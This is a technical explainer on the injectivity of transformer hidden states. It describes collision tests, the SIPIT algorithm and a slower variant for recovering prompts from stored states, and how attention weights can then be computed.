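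The theorem assumes a random starting point, gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, and smooth activation functions in the MLPs. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known model families and found that all used suitable activations. The training condition is more restrictive, because the proof covers gradient descent on full datasets or small batches but not optimizers such as Muon and AdamW, which He and colleagues, for example, used. One can also create a collision deliberately by giving two vocabulary tokens the same embedding.

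The theorem also doesn't give a minimum distance between the states. Computers round numbers, so two states that differ in theory could be identical in memory. To check this, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions. The smallest distance in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, compared with their collision threshold of 0.000001, and distances generally grew with depth. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly pieces of code that differed only in trailing blank lines.

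They also took the ten prompts whose states were closest to those of other prompts and added every possible next token to each. For Gemma3-1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. These tests cover a tiny part of all possible prompts, but it is the part where collisions seemed most likely.

### Rebuilding a prompt from its states

An injective function can still be very hard to reverse. Trying every five-token prompt in GPT-2's vocabulary would take about 3 × 10²³ runs. SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, avoids this by using the states at all positions of one layer. The state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so the algorithm can work from left to right:

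1. Start with an empty prompt.
2. Add a candidate token and run the model up to the chosen layer.
3. Compare the new state with the stored one for that position. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token and move on. Otherwise try another candidate.
4. Stop when every position has a token.

For "The capital of France is", the first step finds "The" without using the later tokens. At the fourth position, the algorithm has already recovered "The capital of", and only "France" reproduces the stored state. Recovering all five tokens takes at most 5 × 50,257, or about 250,000, trials.

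SIPIT usually tries far fewer tokens. It treats the unknown token's embedding as a continuous vector, uses gradients to move it toward a value that reproduces the stored state, and tries nearby vocabulary tokens first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to four bits, SIPIT recovered all of the 10-token test prompts and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Recovery still works when the stored states contain small errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates' states.

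SIPIT requires the model's weights and the states at every position. By the theorem, the final state at the last position is enough to determine the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state alone to future work.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a slower variant on the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small. This variant first optimizes the continuous vector, then tests the nearest vocabulary tokens in order before choosing one. A 10-token prompt counted as recovered only if every token was right.

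| Setting | Optimization steps | Tokens tested at most | Text | Prompts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 10.0% |
| Fast | 600 | 100 | C4 (web pages) | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | C4 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | C4 | 97.5% |

The baseline's 66.9% accuracy on whole prompts understates its accuracy per token, which is about 96% when the preceding tokens are right. The best setting may test up to a fifth of the vocabulary at each position, so it relies partly on brute force. Most errors involved common function words, which have many close neighbours among the embeddings. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every token, taking 0.65 seconds per token compared with 30.6 seconds for the high-accuracy setting.

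Someone using the slower method can tell whether the recovery worked without knowing the original text. After choosing a token, Słowikowski and Majewski run it through the model and measure how far the resulting state is from the stored one. The total error stays around 10⁻¹¹ when the whole prompt is right. If a token is wrong, the error jumps at the first wrong token and is about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt.

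### From the recovered prompt to the attention weights

The states can determine the whole prompt even though the logit lens often fails to show the attended token, because different states can have the same top token. In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to each. The next token is "dog" every time, so a lens on the last layer would print "dog" for all of them. But the two closest final states in Mistral-7B were still 3.494 apart, so the states distinguish all 10,000 prompts.

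The unembedding may preserve this information. GPT-2 has many more vocabulary tokens than dimensions, so the complete list of scores can preserve nearly everything about the normalized state. No simple rule turns these scores back into a prompt, but SIPIT can recover the prompt by running the model on each candidate and comparing the results.

Recovering the prompt doesn't by itself show which token a head weighted most. For example, "The capital of France is" has five tokens, and each head has its own weights for them when it reads from the last position. We can find these weights by running the model on the recovered prompt and recording them. Many sets of weights could have produced the same head output, but the prompt and the model's matrices determine which set the head computes.

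If the stored states are the ones that entered the head's layer, the analyst can compute the attention weights without recovering the prompt. The analyst multiplies the states by W_Q and W_K, applies the model's position encoding if it has one at this step, and computes the weights from the resulting queries and keys.

| What is available | How to get a head's attention weights |
|---|---|
| The model and the prompt | Run the model and record them |
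| The model and all states entering the head's layer | Compute the queries and keys from the states |
| The model and all states from an earlier layer | Run the remaining layers up to the head |
| The model and all states from a later layer | Recover the prompt, then run the model |
| The model and only the last position's final state | No efficient general method, although the state almost surely determines the prompt |
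| States without the model | Only a guess from a probe, if labelled examples from the same model exist |

The new run has to match the original one. If someone added a steering vector or ablated a head during the original run, the unmodified model could give different attention weights for the same prompt. If the change affected the stored states, it would usually show up during recovery, because no candidate token would reproduce those states.
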